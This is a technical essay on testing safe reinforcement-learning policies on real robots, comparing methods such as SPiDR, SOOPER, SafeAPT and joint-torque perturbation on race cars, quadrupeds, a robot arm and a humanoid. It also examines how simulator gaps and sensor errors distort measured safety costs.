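A physical robot is subject to every effect that a simulator leaves out, including the ones nobody has thought of. But each run takes real time and can break something. A grid of tests totaling 10 billion steps takes about two days on a graphics card, but would take more than five years on a robot running at 60 steps per second. Hardware tests therefore compare a few policies over a few runs, usually with one setting of the physical parameters.

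### Policies that ran on real machines without further training

To test SPiDR on physical robots, As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, with a penalty for disagreement between simulators. They then ran five trials on a remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, and ten on a Unitree Go1, which had to follow commands for its forward, sideways and turning speed. SPiDR's policies stayed within the safety constraint's limit on both robots. Policies trained with plain domain randomization far exceeded the limit, although they had satisfied the constraint in simulation.

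On the Go1, each command lasted 1,000 control steps. The robot then followed the reversed command, with some noise added, for another 1,000. Every policy received the same sequence of commands. The cost was 1 on any step when a joint was in the outermost 25% of its range. This limit is meant to keep the legs from hitting each other, which can make the robot fall or damage it even if no joint has reached its stop.

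As and colleagues repeated the Go1 test with PPO instead of their usual learning algorithm and got the same pattern, so the result probably doesn't depend on one algorithm. They also tried a simpler way to make the car more cautious, by training with a stricter budget of either 7.5 or 0. This lowered the real cost but didn't bring it within the real budget. The comparison is slightly unfair to strict budgets, because the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the constraint when the budget was 0.

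As and colleagues trained the policies without real data but used real data to choose among them. They tried penalty weights of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65 on the car and found that 45 was enough for it to satisfy the constraint and still reach the goal. A designer who has only one attempt can't run this search, so the relevant policy for them is the one with the largest weight.

The samples are small. The average cost doesn't show whether all ten Go1 trials stayed within budget, and even if they did, that would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The contrast with domain randomization is more convincing than the within-budget results because it appeared on two very different machines and, on the Go1, with two learning algorithms.

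RAMU, the method of Queeney and Benosman, did much worse on the Go1 than expected from its simulated results. It followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. As and colleagues used RAMU with its default settings and a single training simulator, and they suspect that the lack of domain randomization caused the falls. The two methods can be combined, but As and colleagues didn't test the combination.

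### Learning on the car itself

Wendl and colleagues used a similar race car to test SOOPER, which hands control to a cautious policy when the forecast cost reaches the budget. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. It ran at 60 Hz, with delays in carrying out commands and in the motion-capture system that tracked its position. The cautious policy came from a simulator, and SOOPER then learned from the real car's driving. Over five random seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and kept the average cost within budget throughout.

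The doubling depends on the starting policy, because a slow, cautious one leaves a lot of room for improvement. The cost record is more important because it covers the period when the agent was still making mistakes. It also includes the effects of delays and tyre behaviour that nobody had to model.

In a second experiment, the cautious policy came from recorded driving instead of a simulator. Wendl and colleagues collected 25,000 transitions, which they describe as roughly ten minutes of data, although at 60 Hz this is about seven minutes of driving. They trained the policy on these transitions, with a penalty on reward and cost wherever its learned model of the car was uncertain. SOOPER again improved on the starting policy without exceeding the cost budget.

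The recordings contain the car's real delays and tyre forces, so this approach avoids errors in the simulator's equations. But a simulation-trained policy drove the car while the data were collected, so the data collection itself relied on a simulator. The experiments with SPiDR and SOOPER also don't independently confirm each other, because the two teams overlap and both ran their car tests on the same task.

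### Choosing from a repertoire of policies

The earlier *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) also learns on the real machine, but only by choosing among finished policies. It first builds a repertoire of policies in simulation, each for a different outcome. It runs every candidate under several physics settings and scores its safety in each, with higher scores being safer. For each outcome, it keeps the candidate whose lowest score is highest.

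On the real robot, SafeAPT tries one policy per episode and uses the results to correct the simulated predictions of reward and safety. It considers a policy only if

$$\mu_c - \kappa\,\sigma_c \ge \lambda$$

where $\mu_c$ is the predicted safety score, $\sigma_c$ the uncertainty of the prediction, $\lambda$ here the lowest acceptable score, and $\kappa$ the degree of caution. If the predictions are accurate and their errors follow a normal distribution, $\kappa = 2$ limits the chance of a violation to 2.3% per episode. After a few episodes, $\sigma_c$ shrinks for similar policies, so SafeAPT can try ones that come closer to the limit.

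The hardware test used a Kuka robot arm to hit a hockey puck across a table. The puck had to stop at a target 10 cm from a safety boundary without crossing the boundary. In simulation, Kaushik and colleagues varied the friction coefficient between puck and table from 0.4 to 0.7. A puck that leaves the stick at 2 m/s slides 0.51 m when the coefficient is 0.4 and 0.29 m when it is 0.7, so a strike suited to one surface can miss the target badly on another.

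Each method ran eight times on the real arm, with 15 episodes per run, and SafeAPT had no violations. The table compares these results with the simulated version of the same task, where each method had 15 runs of 20 episodes. The percentages are violations per episode.

| Method | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0.4% | 0% |
| SafeAPT, one friction value in simulation | 4% | 20% |
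| Constrained optimization without a repertoire | 6% | 5% |
| SafeAPT without safety learning on the robot | 79% | 29% |

The last row shows that real data matter for this method, even though each simulated safety score is the worst over several friction values. Without real data, the robot relies on those scores alone. The second row supports varying friction in training, since a repertoire built for one friction value led to violations in a fifth of real episodes. The baseline without a repertoire had few violations, but it earned much less reward before its first violation, 0.43 out of a possible 1 compared with SafeAPT's 0.97.

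### Changing a parameter on the machine

An experimenter can also change a physical parameter on the machine itself. In *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* (2021), Lutter, Mannor and colleagues added weights to a physical pendulum and cart-pole, and compared controllers across the different masses. In such a test, the experimenter knows the exact size of the change, and the friction, delays and flexibility are those of a real machine. They measured task performance, so the experiment doesn't show how the weights would affect whether the controllers satisfy a safety constraint.

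The same procedure could separate two causes of a safety failure: the change in mass itself and effects that the simulator leaves out. The experimenter would run one policy on the robot with and without the weight, then repeat both runs in a simulator with the same change in mass. If cost rises by 5 in the simulator and by 20 on the robot, most of the rise on the robot comes from something the mass parameter doesn't capture, such as a motor that overheats under the extra load.

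### Delays, noise and faulty sensors

A delay is a clear case of an effect that no physical parameter can imitate. Consider again the pole on a cart whose controller sets the cart's acceleration to $k\theta + k_d\dot\theta$, a rule that can steady a pole of any length if nothing is delayed. If the measurements are $\Delta$ seconds old when the controller uses them, the pole instead follows

$$\ddot\theta(t) = \frac{3}{2L}\left[g\,\theta(t) - k\,\theta(t-\Delta) - k_d\,\dot\theta(t-\Delta)\right].$$

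Suppose $k = 2g$ and the designer has chosen $k_d$ to give a damping ratio of 0.7 at length 1.0. If the delay exceeds 0.15 seconds, the pole swings more and more widely. An experimenter could test this controller on every pole length in the Real-World RL Suite without seeing it fail, even though a moderate delay would topple the pole.

Two changes that are harmless separately can make the pole fall when combined. The same controller can balance a pole of half the default length without a delay, and the default pole with a delay of 0.13 seconds, but it fails with the short pole once the delay exceeds 0.11 seconds. A stuck sensor has an effect similar to that of a delay that grows until the sensor recovers.

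Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested such combinations in the Suite's combined challenge, which adds delays, noise and sensor faults to changed physics. On the cart-pole, the reward of the D4PG algorithm fell from 860 without these difficulties to 482 at the easy level, 175 at medium and 108 at hard. The reward fell by 44% even at the easy level, where the pole's length varies by only 10%. Because everything changes at once, these figures don't separate the loss caused by the pole from the loss caused by the sensors.

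The combined challenge left out safety, and its rewards can't replace the missing costs. An agent with a low reward may have stopped trying to swing up the pole and left the cart safely in the middle of the track, or it may have kept trying with old measurements and repeatedly run past the limit.

Wendl and colleagues measured cost under noise, but only in simulation. They added uniform random noise of up to ±0.25 to every action, where actions range from −1 to 1. Although the cautious policies had trained without this noise, SOOPER stayed within the cost budget on all five tasks and lost little reward.

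The result is useful because SOOPER's theory assumes a different kind of noise, Gaussian noise added directly to the next state. But noise independent from step to step mostly cancels out. Over 60 steps, or one second on the race car, random errors of up to 0.25 add up to about 1.1 in a typical run. A motor that is always off by 0.25 in the same direction would accumulate an error of 15. A policy can therefore pass this test and still fail with a miscalibrated motor or a steering linkage that pulls to one side.

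### Springs, soft ground and a humanoid

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, give a general argument for why changed parameters miss some effects. Changing a parameter has the same effect on motion as leaving the simulator alone and adding an extra torque at the joints:

$$M\dot v + b = \tau + J^\top f + \tau_p(s)$$

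Here $\tau_p$ is the torque that reproduces a change $p$ in the parameters when the robot is in state $s$. The simulator's equations fix the form of $\tau_p$, so the experimenter can only choose the value of $p$. For example, raising a joint's damping by $\delta$ adds the torque $-\delta\dot q$, where $\dot q$ is the joint's velocity. A spring adds $-k(q-q_0)$, where $k$ is its stiffness, $q$ the joint's angle and $q_0$ its resting angle. When a joint is held still away from $q_0$, the spring exerts a torque but damping does not, so varying the damping cannot reproduce the effect of a spring.

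Cha and colleagues trained a walking policy with extra torques from small neural networks. They gave these networks new random weights in every episode and never trained them, so each episode had its own pattern of disturbances, limited to 50 Nm per joint. They compared this policy with one trained on randomized physical parameters and another trained with random torques that don't depend on the robot's state. Training for all three policies also included delays of up to 10 milliseconds.

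The robot was TOCABI, a humanoid 180 cm tall that weighs about 100 kg. Its motors drive the joints through gears with a ratio of 100 to 1, which makes the actual torque hard to predict. The table gives the main results. In the first four tests, policies trained in one simulator ran in another, MuJoCo, with a command to walk at 0.8 m/s.

| Test | Randomized parameters | Random torques | Random networks |
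|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, default joints | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| MuJoCo, largest joint damping and friction | 0.17 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| MuJoCo, springs at the joints | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| MuJoCo, soft rough ground and altered feet | 0 of 3 runs stayed up | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Training simulator, trained parameter ranges | 94.1% success | 82.3% | 99.7% |
| Training simulator, wider ranges | 89.5% success | 77.9% | 98.4% |
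| Real robot on a gym mat | all fell | some failed | all succeeded |

The policy that was most robust to changes in damping and friction moved at 0.72 m/s under the largest of those changes, but at only 0.36 m/s with springs. With the same springs, two of the three policies trained on randomized parameters collapsed and the third didn't move forward. Tests that varied only damping and friction would not have shown how much worse the policies would perform with springs.

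The springs have a stiffness of 250 Nm per radian, so they apply 50 Nm to a joint that is 0.2 radians from its resting angle, which equals the largest disturbance that the random networks produced in training. A walking robot's knees bend further than that, so the springs tested the best policy on disturbances that were larger than any in training and also different in form.

The springs only roughly imitate flexible joints. In a real robot, the flexible part sits between the motor and the limb, so the motor can turn before the limb does. The springs in this test instead pull each joint towards a fixed angle. Their stiffness is also a simulator parameter that an experimenter could have randomized during training. Some "unmodelled" effects are parameters that nobody thought to vary, and adding them to the test takes very little work.

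The policy trained on randomized parameters averaged 0.42 m/s at a command of 0.8 m/s, which implies an error of at least 0.38 m/s. This is hard to reconcile with another test in MuJoCo with default settings, where Cha and colleagues report a typical error of 0.20 m/s for the same policy and command. The two tests may have used different command sequences, but the baseline's poor start makes its later results harder to interpret.

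The study records walking speed and falls but doesn't define a cost or budget. A fall by a 100 kg robot would count as unsafe under almost any rule, so the results on soft ground and the gym mat are relevant to safety. The loss of speed with springs is less clearly relevant, because a slow robot isn't necessarily dangerous.

### A different set of equations

Some tests add springs or delays to the simulated machine. The simulated race-car task instead replaces the equations of motion, so a policy trained without tyre forces has to drive a car that has them.

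A simple calculation shows what the training model misses. If a car always travels where its wheels point, the radius of its turn depends only on the distance between the axles and the steering angle. With axles 0.2 m apart and a steering angle of 20 degrees, the radius is 0.55 m at any speed. On a real floor, the tyres have to supply the sideways force, and the car can't turn more tightly than

$$R_{\min} = \frac{v^2}{\mu g}$$

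where $v$ is its speed and $\mu$ the friction coefficient. With $\mu = 0.8$, the tyres can hold the 0.55 m turn up to about 2.1 m/s. At 3 m/s, the tightest possible turn has a radius of 1.15 m, so the car runs wide and may hit whatever is on the outside of the bend.

Changing the training model's parameters doesn't reproduce this effect of speed. A longer wheelbase or weaker steering widens the turn at every speed, even at low speeds, where the original model was already correct. A range of values might include one that gives the right radius at 3 m/s, but a policy trained on it would learn that slowing down doesn't tighten the turn, when on the real car it does.

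### Can wide randomization cover what it leaves out?

Defenders of domain randomization usually argue that it doesn't have to model every effect, because if a policy can handle a large enough variety of machines, the real one may look like another variation. Some of the hardware results support this. Cha and colleagues' policies from all three kinds of training walked successfully on the ordinary laboratory floor, which was uneven and slippery, though the simulator surely got many of its details wrong. The policy trained on randomized parameters followed turning commands most accurately.

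The policies trained on randomized parameters all fell on the gym mat. Their training had varied link masses and ground friction by up to 40% above or below the default, and had also included changes in motor strength, sensor errors and random pushes. None of these changes simulates ground that gives way under the foot, as the 6 cm thick mat does. In the simulated race car, a wider throttle range did not make domain randomization safe either.

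As and colleagues didn't report the same experiment on the real car or the Go1, so wider ranges might have made domain randomization safe on those two machines. They argue that larger ranges can often improve safety, but that a designer who needs to ensure safety should add pessimism.

Whether caution helps on a real robot depends largely on whether it keeps the robot away from conditions where the simulator is wrong, as it does on the race car. Below about 2 m/s in the turn described above, the simple and detailed models agree, so a policy that drives slowly for any reason will avoid the error. As and colleagues attribute SPiDR's success in avoiding overshoot on the real car to its slower driving, which didn't require the penalty to contain any information about tyres.

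However, caution doesn't help with every effect. In the delayed pole example, a gentler controller with $k = 1.2g$ and the same damping ratio tolerates a delay of only 0.13 seconds, slightly less than the stronger controller, because gravity keeps tipping the pole during the delay. Similarly, a robot standing on a soft mat sinks even if it moves carefully.

Randomized disturbances with a more flexible form seem to cover more effects than randomized parameters do. The policy trained with random networks coped with both springs and mats, although the networks contained neither. This supports a version of the defence in which disturbances vary in form as well as size. The evidence comes from one humanoid and a handful of trained policies, though, and nobody in that study measured a safety budget.

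### Do simulated rankings hold on real robots?

A benchmark could still be useful if it ranked methods correctly but got the amount of harm wrong. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested this for navigation. They scanned a laboratory, built a copy of it in simulation and ran nine navigation models in both. With the simulator's original settings, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. After they adjusted the settings, it rose to 0.844.

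The figure was low because the simulator let the robot slide along a wall after bumping into it, and the models had learned to use this as a shortcut. The same flaw would be worse in a safety benchmark, because it rewards the collisions that the constraint is supposed to prevent. But the study measured success in reaching a goal, so its correlations don't measure how well simulated violations predict real ones.

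None of the four robot studies with SPiDR, SOOPER, SafeAPT and TOCABI reports a comparable correlation for safety. SafeAPT's two hockey experiments come closest because they tested the same four methods on a simulated and a real arm. The safest and least safe methods are the same in both, but the middle two swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. With only four methods, one in six random orderings would give a correlation at least that high.

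The middle two methods may have swapped places because of noise in the simulated results, where the difference between them is only slightly more than one standard error. On the real arm, it is about 3.5 standard errors. The absolute rates are a bigger problem for predicting harm. The method with one friction value had violations in 4% of simulated episodes and 20% of real ones, so a designer who relied on the simulated rate would have underestimated the real rate by a factor of five.

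The humanoid results show that the ranking can depend on the simulated test. In the training simulator, the success rate of the policy trained on randomized parameters was about 12 percentage points higher than that of the policy trained with random torques. The order was reversed on the gym mat, as it was in the MuJoCo tests with springs and soft ground and the MuJoCo test with higher damping and friction.

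A likely reason is that the test in the training simulator favoured the first policy, because it used the parameter ranges on which that policy had trained. The other two policies had not trained on most of those ranges. The version of the test with wider ranges went only 10% beyond the training limits. Cha and colleagues say its friction range, 0.7 to 1.3 times the default, was well outside the training limits, but their table gives a training range of 0.6 to 1.4 for the policy trained on randomized parameters, which already covers the test range.

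The policy trained with random networks came first in all of these tests, and changing the simulator affected only the order of the other two. Running the policies in a second simulator, or adding an effect that no method trained on, makes the methods more equally likely to face unfamiliar conditions.

RAMU's results suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. RAMU performed comparably to SPiDR on four simulated machines from the Real-World RL Suite, but the real Go1 fell in most trials when running RAMU's policy. The simulated and real tests used different tasks and different machines, and the Go1 comparison counts completed runs instead of safety cost. A proper test would run the same policies on a simulated and a real Go1, with the same commands and the same safety cost, and include enough methods to give a meaningful correlation between simulated and real results.

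### Costs that the sensors may miss

SPiDR's theory allows the real robot's dynamics to differ from the simulator's, but it assumes that the cost function is the same. Even with the same formula, the cost recorded on the robot can be wrong, because the robot has to compute it from measurements, while the simulator uses the true state.

As and colleagues chose the Go1's joint-angle cost partly because the robot measures joint angles accurately and reliably, without estimating them from other readings. This makes the recorded cost trustworthy, but it also means the available sensors partly determined which harm was measured. Under this rule, a robot that falls and lies still with its legs half bent adds no further cost, so the falls in the RAMU comparison had to be counted separately.

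As printed, the formula for that cost flags a joint whose angle is above 0.75 times its upper limit or below 0.75 times its lower limit. For a knee that can bend only between −2.8 and −0.9 radians, 0.75 times the upper limit is about −0.68, which the knee can't reach, so the formula would never flag the upper end of its range. The accompanying description suggests that both ends should count, and the software may handle this correctly.

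On the race car, the cost of a collision is the car's kinetic energy, which depends on its speed. The motion-capture system measures only position, so a filter estimates speed from the positions, and this estimate lags behind sudden changes. If a 1 kg car accelerating at 5 m/s² hits a tyre at 2 m/s and the estimate is 0.1 seconds behind, the recorded speed is 1.5 m/s and the recorded cost is 1.1 J instead of 2 J. The error is largest when the car is speeding up into an obstacle, which is the case a designer would most want to detect.

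The car doesn't need a contact sensor, because the formula counts a collision whenever the car's measured position is within a set distance of an obstacle's known position. If the car pushes a tyre aside, the formula uses the wrong position until someone puts the tyre back or updates its recorded position. Until then, the car could hit the tyre in its new place without the formula counting a collision. A bumper switch, or a person counting collisions on video, would catch this error.

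Kaushik and colleagues' hockey table had a simple physical check on the camera measurements used for its safety score. A ceiling camera tracked the puck's position, and a row of wooden cubes marked the edge of the safe area. A puck that crossed this edge would have to hit a cube or pass between two of them, regardless of what the camera recorded.
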